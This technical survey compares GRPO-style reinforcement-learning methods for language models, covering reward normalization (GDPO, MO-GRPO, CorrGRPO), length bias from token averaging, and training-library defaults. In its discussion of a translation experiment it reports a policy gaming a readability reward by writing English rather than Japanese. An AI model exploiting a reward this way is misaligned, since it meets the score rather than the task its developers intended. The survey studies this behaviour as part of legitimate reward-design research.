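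GDPO does not remove every tie. With equal weights, an untagged right answer and a tagged wrong one still tie if the two rewards have the same standard deviation in the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the normalized scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for one reward and exactly the opposite for the other, although the paper says they are nonzero.

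### Tool calling

In the tool-calling experiment, the policy had to reason, call the right functions and answer, with each step in its own tags. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, parameter names and values matched the reference. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five training runs.

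| Model and training | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3B, before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, though the format gain on the larger model was under a point. Part of the improvement may come from reweighting. A format reward with a range of 1 has little influence next to a correctness reward with a range of 6, and GDPO puts the two on the same scale. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would have shown how much of the improvement came from reweighting.

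The run that did not divide by the standard deviation never learned the format. Fewer than one in twenty responses had the right format at the start, and without that division, a small reward that the policy rarely receives gives a weaker signal.

### Mathematics with a length limit

For mathematics, Liu, Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, even if the answer was wrong. They trained for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per question and several of DAPO's changes, including dynamic sampling. If their dynamic sampling filters groups by the number of correct answers, as DAPO's does, it removes groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so this experiment compares the two methods mainly on groups with some of each.

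The table's first column of numbers is the plain average of the reported accuracies on five benchmarks, and the last column is the share of AIME responses that were longer than 4,000 tokens. "Conditioned" means only correct answers could earn the length point.

| Model and training | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME over limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation 1.5B, before training | 51.7 | 29.8 | 91.5 |
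| GRPO | 51.8 | 23.1 | 10.8 |
| GDPO | 55.0 | 29.4 | 6.5 |
| R1 distillation 7B, before training | 68.0 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO | 68.9 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditioned | 68.3 | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditioned | 70.3 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 71.8 | 63.7 | 71.3 |
| GRPO | 70.6 | 54.6 | 2.5 |
| GDPO | 70.9 | 56.9 | 0.1 |

With the unconditioned reward, GDPO's average accuracy is 3.2 points higher than GRPO's on the smallest model but only 0.6 and 0.3 points higher on the others. On the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, so the gap there also depends on when training stops. GDPO kept more responses within the limit on every benchmark and model, which is a more consistent result than its lead in accuracy.

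Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness. With the unconditioned reward, neither method got back to the starting accuracy on AIME, where the untrained models usually needed more than 4,000 tokens.

### Conditioning an easy reward on a hard one

Reducing the weight on length did not reliably fix this. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 on the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

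The way normalization treats rare failures may explain this. Suppose eight of the 16 responses in a group are right, and only one response, a right one, exceeds the length limit. Under GDPO, that response gets +1 for accuracy and −3.87 times the weight for length, so its advantage is negative if the weight is above 0.26. Under GRPO, the threshold is 0.53. Above these thresholds, training makes the long correct response less likely, whatever the developer meant the weight to express.

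Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore advise giving the easy reward only to responses that reach a set score on the hard one. In this example, a response earns the length point only if its answer is correct. A short wrong answer then scores 0 and a long correct one scores 1, so they no longer tie under either method. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward steadily increased the share of long responses, as it should.

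Conditioning the length reward brought GDPO's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while keeping nearly seven in eight responses within the length limit. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3% and exceeded the limit more than twice as often. But the 4.4-point difference in accuracy between GDPO and GRPO amounts to little more than one AIME problem.

The two methods also treat responses within a group similarly once the length reward is conditioned on correctness. If four of eight answers are right and two of those are short, GRPO gives the short right answers an advantage of +1.51, the long right answers +0.30 and the wrong answers −0.90. GDPO gives them +2.73, +0.42 and −1.58, which is nearly the same pattern on a larger scale. The methods differ more between groups. If only one of eight responses is right, GRPO's update is the same whether that response is short or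 long, while GDPO's is twice as large when it is short, because the response then earns both rewards.

The paper also reports a coding experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for running without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

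### Earlier and independent versions

Before GDPO, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed normalizing each reward within the group and adding the results, without weights or a batch step. The paper showed that a reward's influence under GRPO depends on how much it varies. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 in large groups. After separate normalization, both correlations are 0.71.

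Their translation experiment shows that GRPO can increase one reward at the expense of a weaker one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. The readability formula penalizes difficult Japanese words, and under GRPO the policy learned to avoid them by not writing Japanese. One of its "translations" is a simple English sentence with a readability score of 0.99. A judge model preferred the trained policy's output to the starting model's in 35.6% of cases with GRPO, 42.6% with Dr. GRPO, and 68.8% with separate normalization. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, but this does not rebalance the rewards, so the one with the larger spread still dominates.

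*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposed the same normalization for image classification in January 2026, the month GDPO appeared, and called it Multi-reward Normalization. It also has no batch step. Zhu, Su and Liu trained Qwen2-VL-2B to name types of aircraft, flowers and cars from four labelled images per class, with one reward for format and one for the correct name. Accuracy was higher than with GRPO by 1.1, 2.1 and 0.4 points when they trained all the weights, and by 0.7, 1.5 and 0.6 points when they trained only a small set of added weights.

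These gains are small but all in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues explain them by saying that the format reward saturates early and then dominates the total. But once every response passes the format check, the reward is constant and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. The format reward could therefore matter only while some responses still fail.

### Tests by other groups

Later comparisons are mixed. In *MEMCALIB*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used nine rewards to train models to give each remembered fact the right amount of influence on an answer. On a 100-point scale, GDPO scored 72.3 and GRPO 67.6 with Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the scores were 79.4 and 78.3, a gap about as large as the variation between seeds. With Ministral-3-8B, GDPO scored 77.0 and GRPO 77.2.

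In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards, including ones for format, syntax, correctness and speed. For the three smaller models, average accuracy on four coding benchmarks differed by less than 0.2 points between GRPO and GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.6% before this training, 47.3% after GRPO and 48.9% after GDPO.

Their own method, CorrGRPO, did better than both at every size, with 51.5% on the largest model. It keeps the weighted sum of raw rewards, subtracts the group mean, and divides by

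$$\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\rho_{km}}$$

where $\rho_{km}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $m$ in the group. If only one reward varies, the divisor is 1. The advantages in a unanimous group with a length score are then the same as without any division, so the weight does not cancel and tiny differences stay tiny. No other group's test of CorrGRPO is among these comparisons, so its lead rests on its developers' own runs.

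Two other experiments favour GDPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared separate and combined normalization on Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing only the advantage formula. Separate normalization held its best accuracy through training, while combined normalization peaked early and declined. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator for faithfulness to the prompt and for general appeal. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, but GDPO improved both.

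The clearest negative report is *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons with annotated run logs. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that used a single combined reward and gated the auxiliary scores behind correctness. The plain version, with five rewards, failed because the other rewards diluted the correctness signal. Ichihara and colleagues' formula makes this explanation plausible, since five unrelated rewards at equal weight give a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, between correctness and the advantage. The other three variants are weaker evidence about GDPO, since one crashed, one ran out of memory and one used a more elaborate reward scheme.

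### What separate normalization leaves unsolved

GDPO extends GRPO's problem of magnifying tiny score differences to groups with both right and wrong answers. Suppose seven responses score 0.99 for language consistency and one scores 0.97, half the answers are right, and language has a weight of 0.2. Under GRPO, the lower language score reduces a response's advantage by about 0.008. Under GDPO, it reduces the advantage by 0.60, compared with 2 for a wrong answer. The small constant in the divisor doesn't prevent this, because a typical value is 0.0001, far below these scores' standard deviation of about 0.007. Counting every score above a threshold as 1 is therefore even more important with GDPO than with GRPO.

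A reward that is exactly constant within a group still contributes nothing. If no response has complete tags, the model cannot learn to use them from that group under GDPO. If every answer is wrong, the accuracy reward has no effect, and a length reward that doesn't depend on correctness still makes short wrong answers more likely, though the effect is now proportional to that reward's weight.

The batch step weakens that proportion late in training. With a length weight of 0.1 and half the groups mixed, the advantages at the two ends of Group B are about ±0.21 after step 3. If only 5% of groups are mixed, the batch's standard deviation is much smaller, so these advantages grow to about ±0.62. If no group is mixed, the weight cancels completely and the advantages return to ±1.53. Filtering out unanimous groups prevents this, with the same drawbacks as under GRPO.

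Switching from GRPO to GDPO also changes the effect of existing weights. Normalization removes any factor already built into a reward, so a format score of 0 or 0.1 has the same effect as one of 0 or 1. The weights have to multiply the normalized advantages instead. *Video-FLAIR* assigns weights to seven rewards, but its printed GDPO formula adds the seven normalized rewards without them. Even when the weights are applied in the right place, the same weight can have a different effect than it did under GRPO. For Group B's length score, a weight of 0.1 gives the length term about 6% of the spread of accuracy in an evenly split group under GRPO and 10% under GDPO.

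GDPO also doesn't enforce priorities. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that it is still a form of reward weighting, so conflicting rewards can still pull the same update in different directions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents for caregivers, gives an example with five rewards, one of them for safety. A response that scores 8 for reaching its goal but breaks a safety rule could get a higher advantage than a safe response that scores 5. When one requirement must always come first, the reward has to be designed to enforce that, for instance by withholding the goal score from any response that breaks the rule.

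## Averaging over tokens and the growth of wrong answers

GRPO and GDPO both compute an advantage for each response, but how much each token counts also depends on how the loss is averaged. The original GRPO objective uses per-response averaging, which divides each response's sum over tokens by that response's length. Length therefore affects training even when accuracy is the only reward.

In Group A, the two correct responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Suppose the correct responses have 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the wrong ones 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Per-response averaging divides each response's advantage by its length, so it pushes each token of the 1,000-token wrong response down four times as hard as each token of the 4,000-token one. It also pushes each token of the 1,000-token correct response up three times as hard as each token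 of the 3,000-token one.

Liu and colleagues object that averaging the loss over each response's tokens reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers, so the policy comes to prefer longer responses when it is wrong. *DAPO* raises the same problem for gibberish and repetition in very long responses. It adds that good reasoning in a long correct response also gets little weight per token, so the policy is slow to learn from it.

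### When responses get longer

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so adding up its token updates gives the update for the response as a whole. Ignoring clipping and the KL term, per-response averaging therefore works as if response $i$ had the advantage $A_i/L_i$. If we treat the advantages of right and wrong answers as fixed numbers, the average update for a question is

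$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{A}{L}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{A}{L}\Big]$$

where $o$ is a response and $L$ its length. Training thus raises the average of $A/L$. With lengths in thousands of tokens, a wrong answer in Group A is worth −0.58 at 1,000 tokens, −0.14 at 4,000 and −0.07 at 8,000. The first 3,000 extra tokens gain 0.43 and the next 4,000 only 0.07, so the incentive is strongest for short wrong answers and then fades. Correct answers have the opposite incentive, since their value falls from 1.73 at 1,000 tokens to 0.58 at 3,000.

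Whether the average response gets longer depends on how independently the policy can control the lengths of correct and wrong answers. If it can only lengthen all responses by the same percentage, doing so helps only when the average of $1/L$ is higher among wrong answers, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. That condition roughly requires wrong answers to be shorter, but they are usually longer. In Group A, a uniform increase would lose about 1.7 times as much on the correct answers as it gained on the wrong ones, so the pressure is towards shorter responses.

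*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in crowded images, reports that shorter responses were more likely to have positive advantages early in training. Per-response averaging therefore pushed the policy to list fewer objects, even though crowded images contain many.

But a policy may also learn to write more only when it is stuck. Suppose one parameter scales the length of correct answers and another scales the length of wrong ones. In Group A, a small update would then add about 1.2 tokens to the average wrong answer for each token it took off the average correct one. Group A has three times as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the average length rises. If lengths are about equally spread out in both kinds, the average grows when fewer than half the answers are correct. As the policy improves, wrong answers become rarer, which counteracts this growth.

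Per-response averaging also weakens length penalties on the longest responses. In Group B, where all eight answers are correct, if the length score falls linearly with length and the group's mean and standard deviation are held fixed, one extra token lowers $A/L$ 1/64 as much for an 8,000-token response as for a 1,000-token response. Without the division by length, the extra token would lower $A$ by the same amount for both.

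### Three denominators

GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ in what they divide by. Leaving out clipping, each token of response $i$ has the weight

$$w_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{A_i}{G\,L_i},\qquad w_i^{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{A_i}{\sum_j L_j},\qquad w_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{G\,C}$$

DAPO uses token-level averaging, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $C$, which Liu and colleagues suggest setting to the maximum response length. The next table uses the lengths above and $C=8{,}000$. Each cell gives the weight per token in millionths and, in brackets, the sum of the weights over the whole response.

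| Response in Group A | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +217 (+0.217) | +62 (+0.062) | +11.7 (+0.012) |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | +72 (+0.217) | +62 (+0.186) | +11.7 (+0.035) |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −72 (−0.072) | −21 (−0.021) | −3.9 (−0.004) |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −18 (−0.072) | −21 (−0.082) | −3.9 (−0.016) |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | −9 (−0.072) | −21 (−0.165) | −3.9 (−0.031) |

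The overall scale of the values in each column matters little because it acts like a learning rate. Within a group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight tokens in the same proportions. Both give every token in a correct response one weight and every token in a wrong response another, so a longer response counts for more in total.

DAPO's denominator still depends on length, but more weakly than GRPO's. If the 8,000-token wrong answer grows to 16,000 tokens, the group's total rises from 28,000 to 36,000, and every token in the group loses 22% of its weight. Under GRPO, only that answer's tokens would lose weight, but they would lose half. Under DAPO's printed formula, a question whose responses are ten times as long as another's also gets a tenth of the weight per token. Code that divides by the whole batch's total token count removes this difference between questions, but the weight per token still falls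 as responses grow during training.

Dr. GRPO's constant removes these effects as long as it stays the same throughout the run. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO's two changes make the gradient noisier. Keeping the full weight on each token of a long response plausibly adds to the noise, since those tokens all share one advantage, which may be a poor estimate of the effect of most of them.

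### Do long wrong answers count too much?

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes token-level averaging, showing that it weights the correct and wrong sides of a group by their average lengths. In Group A, correct answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong answers 4,000, so the wrong answers get twice the total weight. Per-response averaging gives the two sides equal weight.

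What they call a bias is one only if the goal is to weight responses equally. In a large group, the total length hardly depends on any single response, so token-level averaging gives all correct responses the same advantage and all wrong responses another, whatever their lengths. On average, this moves the policy in the direction that raises its chance of a correct answer fastest, without favouring long or short answers among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. Dividing by each response's own length changes that direction.

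Imbalance can still cause problems in practice if a few very long wrong answers dominate an update. Huang and colleagues therefore average over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weight each average by its number of responses. In Group A, each token in a correct response gets a weight of +108 millionths and each token in a wrong response gets −18 millionths, so the two sides balance without favouring short responses within either one.

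The comparison of the three rules left DAPO's other settings unchanged and used groups of 16 responses and 500 training steps. The caps were 2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B. Each cell gives the average accuracy (%) on six benchmarks at its peak and at the last step.

| Model and training set | Per-response | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
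| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced averaging has the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, but in one of those it leads per-response averaging by only 0.3 points. No rule consistently has the best peak accuracy. Token-level averaging has the lowest final accuracy in three settings, which is some evidence that it is less stable.

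Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to response lengths. They expect token-level averaging to do better when lengths vary widely but correct and wrong answers have similar average lengths, and per-response averaging to do better in the opposite case. The lengths they measured fit this explanation, but they compared only two models, so other differences between the models could also explain the results.

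Their plots of the training loss are weaker evidence. With token-level averaging, the loss stayed well above zero, which they took as a sign of skewed gradients. But before the first update on a batch, every probability ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the weighted average of the advantages. In Group A, that is +0.25 with token-level averaging and 0 with per-response averaging. A positive loss therefore confirms that wrong answers are longer, but it is not evidence that the update is worse.

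### Testing Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using only an accuracy reward. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same.

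The results were similar with Llama-3.2-3B. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could look like the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with less growth in length.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but the division by length more likely explains the difference. The standard deviation is the same for every response in a group, so dividing by it cannot favour a long wrong answer over a short one. Dividing by it does give hard questions extra weight, which could affect length indirectly if those questions need longer answers.

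Switching from GRPO to PPO may not remove the length bias. PPO's published objective does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found five open-source implementations that do, including those of TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where all sequences have the same length, so taking the mean is harmless. Response growth in PPO replications is therefore not evidence against the length bias.

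In *DAPO*'s experiments, token-level averaging added only one point of accuracy but made response length grow more steadily. With per-response averaging, length and entropy (a measure of how random the policy's choices are) rose in a way *DAPO* calls unhealthy.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

If the growth comes from how GRPO treats wrong answers, it should disappear when training leaves them out. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number game Countdown. The first run only raised the probability of the correct responses the model had sampled. The second also lowered the probability of the wrong ones, and the third used ordinary GRPO.

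With correct responses only, lengths stayed roughly constant. In the other two runs, most of the growth came from wrong answers, which first shortened and then grew substantially, while correct answers became slightly longer.

Wrong answers may instead get longer because the policy learns to solve the easy questions, leaving hard ones that need longer attempts. The run trained on correct answers is evidence against this, because its wrong answers also became fewer but not longer. However, that run reached only 53.6% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the run trained on both correct and wrong answers and 71.4% for GRPO, so its wrong answers probably still included more easy questions. The 1,024-token cap also left little room for long reasoning.

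Samineni and colleagues blame the growth on spreading one advantage evenly over all tokens and scaling it by length. But leaving out wrong answers changes more than how training treats length. With Dr. GRPO's advantages and large groups, the average update for a question splits as follows, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer:

$$\nabla p=\underbrace{(1-p)\,\nabla p}_{\text{from correct responses}}+\underbrace{p\,\nabla p}_{\text{from wrong responses}}$$

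Training only on correct responses and training only on wrong ones both raise the chance of a correct answer, but the first puts more weight on hard questions and the second on easy ones. The two runs can therefore produce responses of different lengths even if neither divides by response length.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran the same kind of test on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distillations. They computed GRPO's advantages as usual, then removed either the correct or the wrong responses before the update. The table gives accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, first with responses capped at 32,768 tokens and then at 8,192.

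| Training | 1.5B, long limit | 1.5B, 8,192 cap | 7B, long limit | 7B, 8,192 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 | 39.3 |
| Correct and wrong | 36.4 | 32.0 | 54.4 | 51.7 |
| Wrong only | 35.0 | 29.7 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| Correct only | 34.0 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 47.9 |

Training on wrong answers alone improved the smaller model almost as much as full training did. On the larger model, leaving out wrong answers lowered accuracy by five points with the long limit. Discarding wrong answers to keep responses short can therefore reduce accuracy.

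The models trained on wrong answers lost more accuracy under the cap, which suggests that they relied more on long responses. On the smaller model, the cap lowered accuracy by 5.3 points after training on wrong answers and by 3.8 after training on correct ones. Mu and colleagues repeated this with Liu and colleagues' unbiased version of GRPO, and the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. Most of the gap remained, so the division by length explains only a small part of it. However, accuracy lost under a cap is an indirect measure of response length, and these differences are small for a test of AIME's size.

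### Dividing by length can also shorten responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\Big)^{1/L_i}$$

The exponent puts the division by $L_i$ back into the gradient. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO.

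They attribute the shortening to clipping. GSPO clips far more tokens than GRPO, and with a looser upper limit it removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter of these. This is consistent with $A/L$, which falls for a correct answer as the answer gets longer. They consider the bias in plain GRPO fairly minor, because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to each step.

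Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. The table compares it with GSPO on two text models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.

| Model and training | Average tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
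| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Responses became 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, and accuracy rose on both tests. The smaller model's MATH500 accuracy also rose from 71.0% to 78.4%. These results support removing the division from GSPO, but they do not show that LUSPO beats GRPO with token-level or constant averaging. Liu, Yin and colleagues compared LUSPO with GRPO only on the vision model, where LUSPO averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, GRPO 44.0% and GSPO 43.6%.

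Removing the same division made responses longer here and shorter in Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO experiments, so a length-unbiased loss does not reliably shorten responses. It removes the length bias that the averaging rule introduces, which makes length depend more on the rewards and on what the questions require.

### Other reasons responses grow

Some growth in response length is useful. Under Dr. GRPO, length still rose with reward early in training, although that method does not favor long wrong answers over short ones. This is likely because working through more steps helped the policy answer correctly, so training reinforced longer responses. On average, a loss that does not divide by response length lengthens responses when the longer ones are more often correct.

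The training questions can also determine whether responses get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision model with GSPO on a dataset of questions about images, and its responses got shorter. When they kept the same loss function but added DAPO's mathematics problems, which require more complex reasoning, its responses got longer.

R1-Zero is the best-known example of responses growing during training. They became steadily longer while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer thinking solely to the model's own adaptation, whereas Liu and colleagues suspect that dividing by length contributed.

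Part of the growth came more directly from a higher token limit. When DeepSeek doubled the limit of 32,768 tokens at about step 8,200, response length and accuracy both jumped, and the paper attributes the jump to the new limit. Per-response averaging does not explain a sudden change at that step. Responses that would have stopped at the old limit could continue, and some could reach a correct answer even before further training. The policy could then also earn rewards for solutions longer than the old limit.

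R1-Zero's training also may not have divided by response length at all. Liu and colleagues based their argument on the 2024 GRPO formula, which includes that division, but the objective printed in the 2026 version of the R1 paper omits it. The newer objective uses a whole-response ratio without GSPO's exponent, so its gradient before clipping is a sum over tokens that is not divided by length. If DeepSeek's code followed this formula, the length bias cannot explain any of R1-Zero's growth in response length. But the code may have differed from the formula, and the paper does not report a run that changes only the averaging rule.

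## Choosing a full configuration and checking a run

The rewards, the divisor, the averaging rule and the group filter affect one another, so a reward weight copied from one recipe can have a very different effect in another. The table below compares six published recipes, all of which first subtract the group's mean reward. The newest are *LANG* and *Nautile-370M* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model. "Not stated" means the published report omits the detail, and "check" means the detail should be looked up in the project's code before copying the recipe.

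| Recipe | Rewards | Divisor | Token averaging | Group filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | accuracy, format and share of target-language words, added together | group's standard deviation | unclear, because DeepSeek's two papers print different formulas | not stated |
| DAPO | accuracy of 1 or −1, overlong penalty from 0 to −1 | group's standard deviation | over all tokens together | removes unanimous groups |
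| Dr. GRPO | accuracy of 1 or 0 | none | divides by a constant | none |
| *Magistral* | 0 for bad format; otherwise 0.1, plus 0.9 if correct, plus 0.1 for language, minus up to 0.1 for length | minibatch's standard deviation | over all tokens in the group | removes groups with identical rewards |
| *LANG* | 1 if language, format and answer all pass, otherwise 0 | group's standard deviation | check | check |
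| *Nautile-370M* | score from a judge model, plus an overlong penalty | none | over all tokens in the group | check |

The effect of a reward weight depends on what the advantage is divided by. *ReasonXL* gives language a weight of 0.2 and format a weight of 0.1, but it calls its advantage "normalized", which doesn't specify the divisor. If the divisor is the group's standard deviation, the size of those weights matters much less in groups where every answer is correct. *LANG* avoids this problem by using a single score of 0 or 1.

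### How Magistral's settings work together

Mistral adds small auxiliary scores to the accuracy reward and divides by the standard deviation of a minibatch. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and well formatted, but one misses the language bonus. That response scores 1.0 and the others score 1.1, which puts it 0.0875 below the group's mean. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation would give it an advantage of −2.65. If the rest of the minibatch looks like Group A, the minibatch's standard deviation is about 0.39 and the advantage is only −0.22, compared with −0.58 for a wrong answer in Group A.

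The group filter would keep this group. *Magistral* describes the filter as removing groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but the condition it prints only requires that at least two rewards in the group differ. With auxiliary rewards, many such groups meet that condition. Keeping them does little harm when advantages are divided by the minibatch standard deviation.

The length penalty has the same shape as DAPO's but goes no lower than −0.1, a ninth of the reward for a correct answer. DAPO's penalty can be as large as half the difference between its rewards for correct and wrong answers. Among responses that pass the format check, correct ones score at least 0.9 and wrong ones at most 0.2.

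For the language bonus, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six languages. It strips formulas and code blocks from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, then runs a fastText classifier on each. A response earns the bonus if all three get the same language label. Mistral reports that these steps were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing, even in languages outside the six, and that the model maintained its performance.

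With the same ratio of accuracy to language reward, Zhang and colleagues' smaller model kept reasoning in English, probably because it was much more accurate in English. Mistral's model may have had a smaller accuracy gap between languages, since it did not start from a distilled model that usually reasons in English. Anyone copying the 0.1 language reward should first measure that gap on the starting model.

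Mistral also removed most unanimous groups before training. It sampled 16 solutions to each problem and dropped the problems that the model never solved or nearly always solved. It then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest and used that model to grade the original set again, because the first pass, which used a weaker model, had probably removed hard but solvable problems. Together with a check for wrong reference answers, this cut 501,000 mathematics problems to 38,000. At 16 responses per problem, each pass over the original set takes about 8 million responses, more than R1-Zero's whole training run used, so this filtering makes sense mainly for a dataset that will be used in several runs.

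For programming problems, the checker picks 20 tests at random and uses the same 20 for every response in a group. If each response had its own tests, one could score higher just because its tests were easier, and GRPO would reinforce it.

### What the libraries do by default

Selecting "GRPO" in a training library does not guarantee the original divisor or averaging rule. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's trainer, listed these defaults in June 2026:

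- The trainer adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum (`multi_objective_aggregation="sum_then_normalize"`).
- It divides by the group's standard deviation (`scale_rewards="group"`).
- It averages over all tokens together (`loss_type="dapo"`).
- It uses no KL term and keeps truncated responses in the loss.
- It samples eight responses per question and stops each one at 256 tokens.

The result combines GRPO's divisor with DAPO's averaging. The token limit is the most dangerous default for a reasoning model because most responses would hit it before reaching an answer, so nearly every group would contain only wrong responses.

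Each loss type implements only part of the method it is named after. Choosing `"dapo"` changes only the averaging. The upper clipping limit stays at 1.2 unless the user raises it, and in November 2025 Hugging Face still marked dynamic sampling as unsupported. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing DAPO also leave truncated responses out of the loss, so an overlong penalty could only discourage responses that finish just under the length limit. Choosing `"dr_grpo"` changes the averaging but not the divisor, so Dr. GRPO also requires `scale_rewards=False`.

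In verl, the default advantage estimator is PPO's, so the user has to select GRPO explicitly. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation and, by default, averages the loss over all tokens. For Dr. GRPO, verl's documentation lists three changes: `loss_agg_mode` becomes `"seq-mean-token-sum-norm"`, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` becomes false, and the KL loss is turned off. GRPO's length bias comes from the averaging rule, but the documentation attributes it to reward normalization, so a user might change only `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` and leave the bias in place.

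Other libraries use the same names for different methods. inclusionAI's *grpo series*, the AReaL library's documentation, lists batch-wide normalization of advantages under "GRPO", so a user should check whether an earlier step has already compared rewards within the group. In NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, dynamic sampling keeps questions whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation, so with a length reward it keeps all-correct groups that DAPO would discard.

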